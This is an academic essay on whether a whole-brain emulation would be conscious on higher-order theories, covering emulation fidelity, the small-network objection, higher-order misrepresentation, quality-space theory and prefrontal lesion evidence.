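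Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of the COMT gene, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant of the gene and greater availability of dopamine are both associated with better performance on working memory tests. An emulation that left out the breakdown of dopamine might therefore have better or worse working memory than the original person. No higher-order theory includes this enzyme, but it could affect the region where many of these theorists place metarepresentations.

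Dopamine might also affect conscious sight. Suppose it normally doubles the signals that reach the reality monitor. If engineers leave dopamine out of the copy, the signals halve but the criterion stays the same, as in Lau's account of blindsight. With the figures from that example, the share of red dots that the monitor accepts would fall from 84 to 50 per cent, and the copy would consciously see fewer of them.

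The engineers could fix this by modelling the dopamine, or they could halve the criterion to match the weaker signals. The second repair is much simpler, and on Lau's theory it would be just as good. But to halve the criterion, they need to know that the brain has such a monitor, where its criterion is, and how dopamine affects it. If the amount of dopamine changes during the day, they also need a variable that tracks it. Someone who knows none of this would do better to copy the chemistry, which would then produce the correct behaviour.

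Linssen and Koene make a similar point with weather forecasts. A statistical model based on recent temperatures and rainfall may predict tomorrow's weather about as well as a simulation of air currents does, but they expect the more mechanistic model to work better in unfamiliar conditions. A classifier trained on a person's past perceptual judgements has the same limitation. It might match the original monitor in ordinary life but fail when the copy first uses a virtual-reality headset. A neuron-level copy would carry over the monitor's method even if nobody understood it, whereas a coarse emulation depends on the kind of understanding that brain emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

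The amount of detail needed will often be a matter of degree. Modellers usually divide a neuron into electrical compartments, sometimes thousands of them. According to Linssen and Koene, the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for when to stop reducing it. Halving the length of a simulation's time steps typically doubles the computing work, and modellers often choose the length by rule of thumb. If the scan misses some synapses, the copy may lose memories, and if it loses part of what it learned about its own perception, it might misjudge that perception.

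Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, suspect that hardware also matters a good deal. They think philosophers have overestimated multiple realisability, because some functions have few workable solutions. Swiss cheese, they note, could not do reality monitoring. A machine that did everything required, efficiently and in real time, might have to resemble a brain so closely that it would "essentially be biological". They accept that an artificial system could in principle be conscious, but do not insist on this.

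Most of this doubt is about practical possibility. A slow emulation could not catch a ball in the real world, but engineers could put it in a simulated world that ran equally slowly, where it would catch the ball on time. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires speed in itself, and not only a match between the speed of the system and that of its surroundings, needs to explain why.

| Detail | Why engineers might have to copy it | Is it part of consciousness itself? |
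|---|---|---|
| Ion channels | They may be unable to predict how neurons fire without them | Not on a functional higher-order theory |
| Dopamine breakdown | It affects working memory and might affect the monitor | Not on a functional higher-order theory |
| Changeable synapses | They store and update what the brain has learned | Continued learning is, for Cleeremans and colleagues, but synapses are not |
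| Speed | Signals from the real world arrive at their own pace | Probably not, if the surroundings can slow down too |
| Living cells | They may be the only efficient hardware | Yes for Block; Brown leaves it open |

### Whether metarepresentation is too easy to build

If metarepresentation doesn't require biological neurons, it might also require very little machinery. For example, a network could have two artificial neurons that respond to a striped patch, one to right tilts and the other to left tilts. A third neuron signals which response is stronger, and a fourth signals the size of the difference between them. The difference is 4 if the first two fire at 7 and 3, but only 1 if they fire at 5 and 4, so the fourth neuron indicates how strongly the network's own evidence supports its answer. If that counts as metarepresentation, and metarepresentation is enough for consciousness, then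 a network of four artificial neurons can consciously see stripes.

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, raised this objection against many theories. They argued that for each theory, a tiny network could meet its conditions but nobody would call that network conscious. Two neurons that excite each other are enough for recurrent processing. Nine neurons in three loosely connected groups can satisfy a well-known measure of complexity. Requiring a larger network does not by itself solve the problem, because ten billion neurons in a row, each linked only to its neighbours, are no better a candidate for consciousness than three. The paper extended the objection to metarepresentation in a single sentence, without describing a network that would meet that condition.

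One candidate is the kind of paired network Cleeremans's group built, in which one network predicts how confident another should be. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) includes these pairs among models based on higher-order thought theories. Hardly anyone thinks training such a pair produces an experience.

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, adds evidence from brains. Animals decline difficult trials and bet less when they are unsure, and researchers have found the confidence signals behind this behavior in parietal and orbitofrontal circuits that also make the decisions. In humans, neural signals of error and uncertainty occur even when people show no explicit awareness of their performance. Yang concludes that metarepresentation is not enough for conscious access, and proposes that the brain must also translate continuous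 sensory activity into discrete symbols. The human findings are a bigger problem for higher-order theories than toy networks are, because they come from systems that are certainly conscious of some things. But they count against a theory only if an uncertainty signal is the kind of metarepresentation that the theory requires.

Higher-order theorists generally reply that it is not. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) renewed the small-network challenge in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, and Michel and Lau present it as a dilemma. If a higher-order thought is a thought in the everyday sense, it is unclear how to apply the theory to anything unlike a human. If it is any two-stage computation, the theory implies that very small networks are conscious.

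Michel and Lau answer on Rosenthal's behalf that the higher-order state need not be an everyday conscious thought but must use concepts, and the fourth neuron has no concept of seeing or of itself. The strength of this answer depends on what it takes to have a concept. No small network has one if that requires being able to combine it with others in indefinitely many thoughts, but a small network might if it only requires being able to sort things into kinds.

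For Lau's theory, they rely mainly on the requirement that the monitor send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. This requirement is the main barrier to counting small networks as conscious, since a few neurons could probably do a crude version of the monitor's sorting. But it makes consciousness depend heavily on something other than the monitor. It is also easier for machines to meet than it was when Michel and Lau wrote that AI systems did not meet their conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, already have beliefs and desires according to many theories of those states. If they are right, such an agent differs from Lau's conscious robot mainly in lacking a working reality monitor.

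Cleeremans and colleagues can answer that the small networks don't care about any of their states and have no social life. Carruthers's dispositional theory can require that a system attribute mental states, and Kriegel can require real integration between the two levels. Fleming's awareness variable is the easiest to reproduce in a small network, but he offers it to explain reports and does not claim it is sufficient for experience. Brown could add a biological condition, but this would exclude every software emulation as well as the artificial networks.

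Someone could instead accept that tiny networks are very slightly conscious. Herzog and his co-authors object that it is then unclear what happens when two of these networks are joined. There might be one larger consciousness or still two small ones, and a human brain might contain millions of small consciousnesses.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that this objection affects most functional theories, not just higher-order ones, because theorists look for simple functions and a simple system can usually perform them. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, likewise observe that every view of consciousness they considered can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways, and that it is unclear how strictly to apply requirements first developed for humans. One possible explanation is that the theories describe what separates conscious from unconscious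 states within a human mind and take the rest of that mind for granted. Consciousness may also require something that all human minds have and small networks lack, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call X.

Whether an emulation would be conscious then depends on what X is. If X is general reasoning, concern for oneself or a history of learning, a working copy of a whole brain would probably have it, even without neuron-level detail. If X is living tissue, no program has it. An engineer who took the argument to mean that only the visual system and its monitor need to be copied would build a larger version of the four-neuron network.

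## Which representation fixes what an experience is like

The argument for coarse emulation addresses whether a copied brain sees a red dot consciously, but not whether the dot would look red to the copy, or green, or only vaguely reddish. Michel distinguishes the "consciousness question", why some states are conscious while others are not, from the "quality question", why conscious states feel the way they do. Lau's reality monitor helps answer only the consciousness question, because it gives the same verdict, "reliable", for a red dot as for a green one.

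Rosenthal also answers the two questions separately. On his view, sensory qualities belong to first-order states, even unconscious ones. In what they call a "divide and conquer" strategy, Weisberg and Rosenthal explain these qualities by their role in telling things apart, and explain consciousness by higher-order awareness. The division isn't clean, because the thought "I, myself, am seeing red" also mentions a colour, so the two levels can represent different colours. If it were clean, an engineer could rely on the copy's visual system for the colour and on its prefrontal cortex for the consciousness.

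### Green seen and red represented

Suppose the card in front of the copy is green and the copy's visual system represents it as green, but a fault between the visual and prefrontal areas causes the copy to have the thought "I, myself, am seeing red". The higher-order thought is wrong about the copy's visual state, whereas in an ordinary illusion the visual system is wrong about the card. According to Kirkeby-Hinrup (2022), in *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?*, Karen Neander called such cases mild misrepresentation. In radical misrepresentation, the copy thinks it is seeing red when it is in no such visual state. The higher-order thought then has no target, and philosophers call it empty.

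Joseph Levine posed a dilemma about the mild case. If the copy has an experience of green, the higher-order thought seems to make no difference to what the experience is like. If it has an experience of red, the visual state seems to make no difference. Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, answers that the experience is of red. The visual state can affect what the experience is like only through which higher-order thought it causes. It still has other effects, such as speeding up or slowing down the copy's responses to what it sees next. The copy might therefore put the card on the green pile when sorting quickly, while insisting that it looked red.

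People do not seem to behave like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to inner-sense theory. If an inner sense could malfunction, someone should occasionally judge immediately that a thing is red while it seems orange to them, and this apparently never happens. One possible reply is that large mismatches are rare because the visual state normally causes the thought about it. Weisberg and Rosenthal find it fairly plausible that a person seeing green might experience turquoise.

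They also explain why such errors seem impossible. People are not aware of their higher-order thoughts, so nothing seems to come between them and their experiences. They also have no other way to check those thoughts, whereas they can check what they see by touching it. People would therefore not notice their own errors, though an experimenter should still be able to catch some of them.

Making the two levels parts of one state, as Kriegel does, does not rule out a mismatch between them. Rosenthal points out that a single state could have the quality of red and also include the claim that it is a sensation of green. Vincent Picciuto raised the same difficulty for Kriegel's theory. He proposed that the higher-order part should "quote" the percept, so that it contains the percept itself instead of a description and therefore cannot get the colour wrong.

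Rosenthal also doubts that there is a real boundary between mild and radical misrepresentation. If the copy thinks it is seeing red while its visual system represents green, we can say either that the thought misdescribes the green state or that it is about a red state that does not exist. If nothing favours one description over the other, a theorist who says the higher-order thought determines the experience in the mild case must say the same when the visual system represents nothing.

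### Block's objection to empty higher-order states

In 2011 Ned Block argued that empty cases refute what he called ambitious higher-order theories. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Consciousness Paradox* defines these as theories that aim to explain phenomenal consciousness. A modest theory explains only some other kind of consciousness. According to *Phenomenally HOT*, a report on one of Block's seminars, a modest theorist can agree with him that a sensation may feel like something even if the person is not aware of having it.

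Suppose the copy's visual system is inactive, but the copy has a higher-order thought that it is seeing red. An ambitious theorist such as Rosenthal holds that this is just like seeing red. If so, the copy is having an experience and must be in some conscious state. By the transitivity principle, a conscious state is one the copy is aware of being in. The only state the copy is aware of being in is a visual state of red, which doesn't exist and so cannot be conscious. The higher-order thought exists, but the copy is not aware of having it, so the thought isn't conscious either. The theory therefore seems to imply both that the copy is in a conscious state and that it is not.

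Block concluded that the higher-order approach is "defunct", a charge Weisberg (2011) quotes and rejects. Farrell (2017), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, agrees with Block that ambitious theories fail. He argues that the outcome depends on what it means for there to be something it is like to be in a state.

Rosenthal denies that a state has to exist to be conscious in the relevant sense. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, illustrate his reply with someone who believes that a colleague wrote a letter of complaint, and has a definite idea of its contents, when the colleague never wrote one. Weisberg and Rosenthal use the example of Macbeth, who is in a sense aware of a dagger that isn't there. On this interpretation, a copy's visual state is conscious if the higher-order thought describes the copy as being in that state, whether or not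 the state exists.

This removes the contradiction, but it means that the visual state isn't really conscious. Jacob Berger accepts something close to this and treats consciousness as primarily a property of persons. That seems a more natural way to put Rosenthal's view than saying that non-existent states are conscious.

Weisberg and Rosenthal also reply that a higher-order thought is never completely empty, because it is always about the person who has it, and that person is always in some state that the thought could be misdescribing. This is true, but it doesn't help much. If the copy's visual system is inactive while its auditory system registers a fan, it is hard to accept that the thought "I am seeing red" is just a very bad description of hearing the fan.

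On Brown's view, the conscious state is the higher-order state, which does exist, so Block's puzzle doesn't arise. But his view implies that people are not normally aware of being in the state that is phenomenally conscious. Lau and Brown keep a version of the transitivity principle, on which having an experience consists in being aware of oneself as being in a first-order state, whether or not that state exists. Rosenthal objects that Brown has mistaken a necessary condition of a conscious state for the conscious state itself. Their disagreement makes little difference for an emulation, because both views are non-relational in the relevant sense. Both imply that a copy with the right higher-order state has an experience of red, whatever its visual system is doing.

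Gennaro and Jonah Wilberg reply that an empty higher-order thought produces no experience. They find it odd that an unconscious thought could produce an experience by itself, when the theory was supposed to explain how a first-order state becomes conscious. Their reading is relational, since it requires both states. Gennaro would also expect no colour experience when the visual state represents green and the thought is about red.

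His theory does allow partial matches. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of associative agnosia, in which people see objects but cannot recognise them. A patient looking at a whistle might apply only the concepts "silver", "roundish" and "object", and would then experience it as a silver, roundish object. A person with an empty higher-order thought would still be aware of themselves as seeing red, which is a problem for any relational reading. Weisberg and Rosenthal ask why that awareness should not be enough for an experience, even if we don't call anything here a "conscious state".

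### Evidence that the two levels come apart

Rosenthal thinks that misrepresentation actually occurs. Some dental patients feel pain during drilling even though an anaesthetic has blocked the nerve or the nerve is dead. Once they are told that they are probably feeling vibration and fear, they feel those instead when the drilling resumes, though they still remember the earlier sensation as pain. Rosenthal infers that they represented themselves as having a pain that they did not have. But even if the nerve in the tooth was dead, expecting pain could have produced a first-order pain state in the brain, just as expecting relief can reduce one.

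Rosenthal gives the example of glancing at a crowd. A person may be aware of red shirts and blue shirts without being aware of any particular shade, although the visual system must have registered particular shades. Block objects that any experience of red must be an experience of some shade of red. Rosenthal replies that this is true of the visual state, but not of what it is like to be in it. Even if he is right, "red" is an accurate though imprecise description of scarlet. The example therefore shows that a higher-order state can leave out detail, which is useful to an engineer, but not that it can be false.

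Change blindness is better evidence. People often fail to notice a large change in a picture and still seem to see the old version, even though tests show that their visual system has registered the new one. Weisberg and Rosenthal conclude that these people are aware of a visual state they are no longer in. A first-order theorist could answer that the visual system briefly holds information about both versions, and that the older information determines what people experience.

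Lau and Brown look for cases in which the first-order state is missing. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid hallucinations of faces, objects and geometric patterns, but otherwise think normally and often know that these are not real. A few of them have damage to the primary visual cortex. Block has favoured a theory in which conscious sight depends on signals returning to this area from later visual areas. If that theory is right, these patients seem to have experiences without the first-order states it requires.

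However, none of the patients had lost the whole visual cortex. Lau and Brown think first-order states are more likely to be in the later visual areas. If so, the hallucinations may involve first-order states after all. Kirkeby-Hinrup, who defends the possibility of misrepresentation, argued in 2014 that these patients are not evidence for it. The hallucinations are a problem for theories that tie experience to the primary visual cortex, but they do not show that an empty higher-order state is enough for experience.

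Lau and Brown also describe an attention experiment by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues. Participants saw striped patches, with stronger contrast where they were not attending than where they were. The researchers chose the contrasts so that d′ was the same in both places. Participants still reported patches more often in the unattended place, whether or not a patch was there.

These results fit a model in which attention makes signals less variable and people apply the same criterion to attended and unattended places. Suppose that attended signals have a mean of 0 without a patch and 2 with one, and a standard deviation of 1, while unattended signals have means of 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 2. In both places d′ is 2. With the criterion at 1.5, people detect 69 per cent of attended patches and 89 per cent of unattended ones, and their false alarm rate is 7 per cent in the attended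 place and 23 per cent in the unattended one.

Lau and Brown count the mechanism that sets the criterion as higher-order because it has to represent how the brain's own signals vary. Brown, Lau and LeDoux add in *The Misunderstood Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* that such biases persisted after extensive training with feedback, which makes a deliberate response strategy less likely. But the participants had first-order signals from the unattended patches, so the experiment suggests only that higher-order processes can make a weak perception seem stronger, not that they can replace it.

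Kirkeby-Hinrup offers an argument that does not depend on any one phenomenon. He assumes that the brain produces conscious states, and points out that brain processes can go wrong without ending consciousness. A signal can degrade on its way from one area to another, or an area can process an intact signal wrongly. If such faults affect the processes behind higher-order states, some of those states will plausibly misdescribe their targets.

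He argues that anyone who holds that no experience ever results must claim that any fault in these processes destroys an experience and never merely distorts it. He considers this claim ad hoc because other brain processes are not so fragile. Damage to the visual system, for example, often changes what people see without making them blind. He concludes only that misrepresentation is plausible, not that anyone has observed it.

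The argument makes mismatches between the two levels seem likely, but it is weaker evidence about what a mismatch feels like. On Gennaro's view, consciousness depends on a match between the levels, as truth depends on a match between a belief and the facts. A belief stops being true as soon as the facts no longer fit it, and we don't need to call truth fragile to explain this. Gennaro likewise doesn't need to claim that a process is fragile. Evidence that mismatches occur therefore cannot settle whether experience then follows the higher-order state or disappears.

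An early emulation would probably have more of these faults than a healthy brain. A signal could degrade where a detailed visual model meets a coarser prefrontal model, and a module with one badly fitted parameter could mishandle every signal it received.

### An emulation with ruined sensory cortex

Suppose engineers copy a person's prefrontal cortex, but the scan has ruined every visual area, so the visual model has no activity. The engineers then put the prefrontal model into the state the person's prefrontal cortex was in when the person looked at a red dot. The copy says with complete conviction that it sees a red dot.

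On the non-relational reading, the copy may be having a full experience of a red dot. The first-order state normally contributes to an experience by causing the higher-order state, which the engineers have caused another way. Without their intervention, the copy would more likely think that it saw nothing, because a silent visual model would not lead the prefrontal model to represent a red dot. The non-relational reading therefore allows the experience but does not predict that it would occur on its own.

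On the relational reading, the copy has no visual experience, although it says the same words with the same conviction. Asking it more questions would not settle which reading is right, but the engineers could easily show that it had lost its first-order vision. If they replaced the red dot with a green one, the copy would go on reporting red, and if they made it guess between the two colours, it would be right half the time. This is roughly the reverse of blindsight, in which patients guess better than chance about things they say they cannot see.

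The non-relational verdict also depends on the copy's thought still meaning "I am seeing red". If thoughts about seeing get their content from present connections with visual states, the thought may have lost its content as well as its targets, because the visual model is silent. On a historical theory of content, the thought could keep the meaning it had in the original brain.

It is harder to say how detailed the emulation's experience could be. Lau and Brown accept that the prefrontal cortex can hold much less visual information than the visual areas, but they argue that the richness of an experience does not depend on how much information the higher-order system carries.

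Like the people who saw Sperling's letters, the copy might, on the non-relational view, represent itself as seeing a crowded street in vivid detail, even though nothing in it specified the colour of any coat. Critics will say that this is like being convinced that one sees a street, not like seeing one. A non-relational theorist has to reply that there is no difference for the person. This is the view's least believable consequence, at least when the visual areas contribute nothing.

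Lau's theory treats the ruined copy differently. Brown, Lau and LeDoux write that, on this theory, consciousness is "jointly determined" by the higher-order areas and the areas that hold the sensory content. Michel also calls the theory relationalist. The monitor's output refers to an address without copying what is there, so it does not specify red. If the output is "address 101 shows the world as it is right now" and address 101 is empty, the theory needs an account of what the copy experiences.

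In a computer, following a pointer to an unused address may return a blank or leftover data, or crash the program. If the copy's belief-forming system gets a blank, it has no colour or shape to form a belief about. Under Michel's definition, a person consciously represents a feature only when the monitor points to a state that represents it, so this copy would not consciously see any feature.

The result is different if the ruined visual model is noisy instead of silent. Random activity at address 101 might happen to represent red, and if the monitor accepted it, the copy would hallucinate a red dot. The copy would then have a first-order state, although one produced by accident, so this would not be an empty case.

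The outcome is less clear if the belief-forming system produces the belief that something is visible but there is no content at the address. The copy might report that something was there but be unable to say what. Fleming's awareness state, which represents presence without content, could produce such a report. Lau's theory rules out an experience of red in this case, but Michel's account leaves open whether there could be an experience of mere presence.

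Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that even a pointer with a full address is enough, because it may not make a person aware of the state in the way the transitivity principle requires. They also find it unclear what evidence could show whether the brain uses pointers or descriptions. Michel suggests that if the prefrontal cortex holds only pointers, researchers should be able to tell from its activity whether a person consciously sees a stimulus, but not necessarily what the stimulus looks like.

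| Theory | Visual system represents green, higher-order state represents red | Visual system silent, higher-order state represents red |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Experience of red | Experience of red |
| Brown | Experience of red, which is the higher-order state itself | Experience of red, which is the higher-order state itself |
| Gennaro | No colour experience | No colour experience |
| Kriegel | The theory does not rule out this mismatch | No colour experience |
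| Lau | Cannot arise in this form, because a pointer does not name a colour | Cannot arise in this form; a pointer to an empty address gives no colour |

### Quality space

If the sensory areas supply the colour, engineers need to know which changes to those areas would alter it. Lau's theory does not cover this, and Michel combines it with quality-space theory. On that theory, red and green look different because people can tell them apart, which reverses the usual explanation.

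Each colour has a position in a quality space, and the distance between two colours is defined by how easily the system can tell them apart. In Michel's example, a surface looks red if the system can distinguish it easily from green, to some extent from yellow, and about equally well from orange and pink. If the system could not distinguish two colours at all, they would look the same. The definition does not refer to neurons, so in principle a machine could have the same quality space as a person.

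The theory also fits how the reality monitor works. Michel points out that a monitor tracking how far a signal stands out from noise also tracks how well the system can distinguish things, and on this theory that ability determines how they look.

Suppose that red, orange and green lie on a line at 0, 1 and 4, in units of d′. Real colours need more dimensions, but three points on a line are enough to compare two kinds of damage. In one copy, engineers double the noise in the visual model, which halves every distance. In another, they merge the red and orange channels, so that both colours produce the same signal at 0.5. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each copy would correctly say which of two colours it was shown first.

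| Pair | Original | Noise doubled | Red and orange merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 (76%) | 0.5 (64%) | 0 (50%) |
| Orange and green | 3 (98%) | 1.5 (86%) | 3.5 (99%) |
| Red and green | 4 (99.8%) | 2 (92%) | 3.5 (99%) |

Doubling the noise seems only to blur the colours. The copy gets worse at every comparison, but red is still closer to orange than to green, and the three distances are still in the ratio 1 to 3 to 4. If the noise is independent from one look to the next, averaging four looks halves it and restores the original distances. Merging the channels removes the difference between red and orange, so the copy will do no better than chance at telling them apart, however many times it looks.

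This assumes that only relative distances matter. If being very easy to tell from green is part of what makes red look red, then halving the distances also changes how red looks. On that stricter version, colours would look different whenever vision became noisier, for example in poor light. Some people may find that acceptable, since colours do look less distinct at dusk.

But relative distances cannot be the whole explanation either. If the noise were twenty times its original level, the ratios would still be 1 to 3 to 4, but the copy would tell red from green only 56 per cent of the time. It is hard to believe that its colours would look the same. As noise increases, qualities probably blur and then disappear, with no sharp boundary between the two.

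The merger also changes green's relations to other colours. Green was 3 units from one colour and 4 from another, and now it is 3.5 from the only other colour left. If a quality consists entirely in its relations to other qualities, green must look at least slightly different, even though the green channel is unchanged. A defender of the theory could accept this or say that small changes in these relations do not produce a new quality.

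Under some arrangements, the theory also could not distinguish colours that ought to differ. If the three colours lay at 0, 2 and 4, red and green would have the same pattern of distances, so nothing in the space would make one of them red and the other green. The original spacing avoids this because it is uneven. Human colour space may or may not be uneven enough in every respect, but engineers who smoothed out its irregularities to save computing power might remove what makes each colour distinctive.

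### Where the detail has to be

The table describes what the visual model can distinguish, and it describes the copy's experience only if experience follows the visual model. Suppose the visual model keeps its original distances, but the prefrontal model has a single concept for both red and orange. The copy would still tell the two colours apart 76 per cent of the time when made to choose, but would say that they looked identical.

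On the non-relational reading, the two colours would look identical to the copy, because it represents itself as having the same kind of experience each time. On Lau's theory, the monitor's pointers would lead to two different sensory states, so the colours could look different to the copy even though it lacked the concepts to describe the difference. On this theory, the engineers could make the colours look identical by merging the two channels in the visual model, or by pointing the monitor to the same address for both.

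Lau's theory therefore puts most of the detail in sensory cortex. The visual model has to preserve the distances between qualities, but the higher-order monitor can be fairly simple. A pointer of twenty binary digits can pick out one of a million addresses, and it doesn't have to be longer when the state at that address is more detailed. The monitor also needs its criterion and its assumptions about noise, but it doesn't need a second map of colour.

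On the non-relational reading, the detail must be in the higher-order states, whether those are in the prefrontal cortex or elsewhere, because every difference in what an experience is like must correspond to some difference in those states. Describing one of a thousand shades at each of a thousand places would take about ten thousand bits. The higher-order states could need far fewer if people take in much of a scene as groups, or represent detail without specifying it. The visual model would matter only as a means of producing the right higher-order states. Engineers could replace it with any device that produced those states from camera images, even if nothing in that device had the original quality space.

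On Gennaro's reading, both the higher-order thought and the visual state need detail, but only as much as the copy's concepts can capture. If the copy's thought is that it is seeing red, the visual state must represent some shade of red, but the exact shade need not match. A finer concept, such as scarlet, would require a closer match to produce an experience of scarlet.

These requirements concern what the models represent and do not translate directly into Sandberg and Bostrom's levels. If average firing rates encode the distances between colours, a population model at level 3 could preserve the whole quality space. If the distances depend on the timing of individual spikes, the visual model would need to be at least level 4. Even a level 5 model could represent red and orange as the same colour if the scan had missed the few connections that distinguish them.

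Engineers who did not know which reading was correct would have to preserve both the distances in the visual model and the descriptions in the prefrontal model, and check that the two agreed. If the visual model represented green while the prefrontal model represented red, the copy would say that it saw red. It would see red if Rosenthal is right, but no colour at all if Gennaro is right.

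## What prefrontal damage, stimulation and recording show in humans

The disputes about mismatched visual and prefrontal models matter to an engineer mainly if the higher-order representations are in the prefrontal cortex. The transitivity principle cannot settle whether they are, but experiments on people can help. If conscious sight depends on prefrontal representations, damaging or disturbing the region should change what people consciously see. Recordings from the region should also differ depending on whether people see or miss something.

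### Which deficit would count

If someone lost every prefrontal representation of their own seeing but kept a healthy visual cortex, it would seem to them that they were blind. They should still guess well about what was in front of them, as people with blindsight do. Almost all real damage is partial, though, and its effects are harder to predict.

The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch (2021), in *Underwhelming force*, gives the most detailed answer. He distinguishes a change in what a person experiences from a loss of it. If the thought "I am seeing red" disappears and nothing replaces it, the person stops experiencing colour in that part of the scene, rather than starting to see green. The nearest known cases come from damage to the visual system, which can leave a blind spot, remove colour, or make a moving car look like a series of still pictures. Kozuch expects prefrontal damage to produce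 gaps of all these kinds. Neighbouring prefrontal neurons rarely represent neighbouring parts of the visual field, and each neuron takes part in many different representations, so the gaps should be scattered and move around.

This prediction assumes that damage deletes higher-order states one at a time. On Lau's theory, damage might instead raise the reality monitor's criterion, with a much milder effect. Suppose that noise has a mean of 0, an ordinary object produces a signal with a mean of 5, and a very brief, faint one produces a signal with a mean of 1.5, all with a spread of 1. If the criterion rises from 1 to 2, the monitor still accepts the ordinary object 99.9 per cent of the time, but its acceptance of the faint one falls from 69 to 31 per cent. The patient would see the room normally and do badly only on laboratory tests that use brief, faint stimuli.

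On both accounts, prefrontal damage should impair people's reports of what they see more than their performance on visual tasks. If both decline together, the damage may simply have weakened the visual signal or the person's attention.

### Patients with partial damage

In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*, Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) briefly showed patients with prefrontal damage a letter, followed by a mask of four other letters arranged in a cross around it. If the mask follows quickly enough, people say they never saw the first letter. The patients needed a gap about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people before they reported seeing it, and this difference was largest after damage to the left anterior prefrontal cortex. The difference remained when the researchers directed the patients' attention to the right place or moment.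 The damage affected reports of seeing the letter more than accuracy in identifying it, and when patients said they had seen the letter, they identified it about as well as healthy people did.

Either a raised criterion or greater caution about saying "I saw it" would explain these results, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Kozuch objects that the effect is far too small, because the patients had only slightly more trouble seeing a stimulus that everyone finds hard to see. This is a good objection to the idea that the damage deleted higher-order states, but a weak one to the idea that it shifted a criterion.

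Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, measured metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence tracks whether their judgements are correct. Two people can have the same accuracy and average confidence but differ in metacognitive sensitivity. For example, two people might each get 70 answers out of 100 right and feel confident about 50 of their answers. The first is confident about 45 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The second is confident about 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which is half of each, so the second person's confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right.

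The researchers tested seven patients who had lost part of the anterior prefrontal cortex to surgery, eleven with temporal lobe damage and nineteen healthy people. Two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds. Participants chose the circle with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The computer adjusted the difference in the number of dots, which averaged about four, so that everyone got about 65 per cent right. Average confidence was also similar across the groups.

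The study compared the groups' metacognitive sensitivity using meta-d′, the d′ that a person with ideal self-knowledge would need to produce the observed match between confidence and accuracy. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives 1 if they use all the information they have. This ratio was 0.88 in the healthy group, 0.84 in the temporal lobe group and 0.46 in the prefrontal group. An accuracy of 66 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. The prefrontal patients' confidence was therefore roughly as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d′ below 0.4, who would get about 57 per cent right.

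In a memory test with the same kind of confidence rating, the prefrontal patients scored 1.04, no worse than the other groups. Their difficulty was therefore with judging their own perception, not with rating scales or self-assessment in general. The group was small, its lesions extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex, and its difference from the temporal lobe group was only borderline statistically significant.

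This is some of the best evidence that the prefrontal cortex represents how reliable a person's perceptions are, but much weaker evidence that these representations make perceptions conscious. Fleming and colleagues did not ask how clearly the patients saw the dots, and they say the study was not designed to investigate conscious access. Someone could see the dots clearly and still be a poor judge of which circle had more.

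### Large lesions on both sides

Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front*, collected cases in which people lost most of their prefrontal cortex, apparently without catastrophic effects. Such a loss should be catastrophic if the prefrontal cortex is necessary for conscious sight. Kozuch (2013), in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, had earlier discussed some of the same patients, along with a group that Robert Heath and colleagues examined in 1949.

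| Case | Damage | What doctors found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, whom Richard Brickner described in 1936 | Surgical removal of most or all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides | Childlike behaviour and boasting, but no visual deficit on perceptual tests |
| Patient KM, 1940 | Near-complete removal on both sides, to treat epilepsy | A higher IQ than before and a normal level of consciousness |
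| Heath's 23 psychiatric patients, 1949 | Removal of various prefrontal areas on both sides | No loss of acuity, visual field or colour vision |
| A young woman, 2000 | Massive damage on both sides, of unclear cause | Poor motivation and planning, but preserved perception |
| A man who fell on an iron spike, 2001 | A wound through both frontal lobes | Marriage, two children, a job and no perceptual complaints |

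Patient A once toured a neurological institute with four other people, including two distinguished neurologists. More than an hour passed before anybody noticed anything unusual about him, and then only because someone had pointed him out. Brickner's book quotes him at length, but Kozuch found no remark in it about the world looking different to him.

Heath's patients are in some ways better evidence, because the researchers tested their vision before and after surgery. They used letter charts, and they looked for blind spots by moving small white objects across a black screen in a candle-lit room. Three had lost specifically the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, which many higher-order theorists consider the most likely location for higher-order representations. None of the 23 patients showed a deficit or said their vision had changed.

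A few patients with frontal damage seem to lose consciousness altogether, but some of them have apparently lost the motivation to respond and still have experiences. Severe damage to the anterior cingulate cortex can cause akinetic mutism, in which a person lies awake and follows people with their eyes but neither speaks nor acts. Some patients who recovered remembered what had gone on around them, and one had been able to follow conversations but had "nothing to say".

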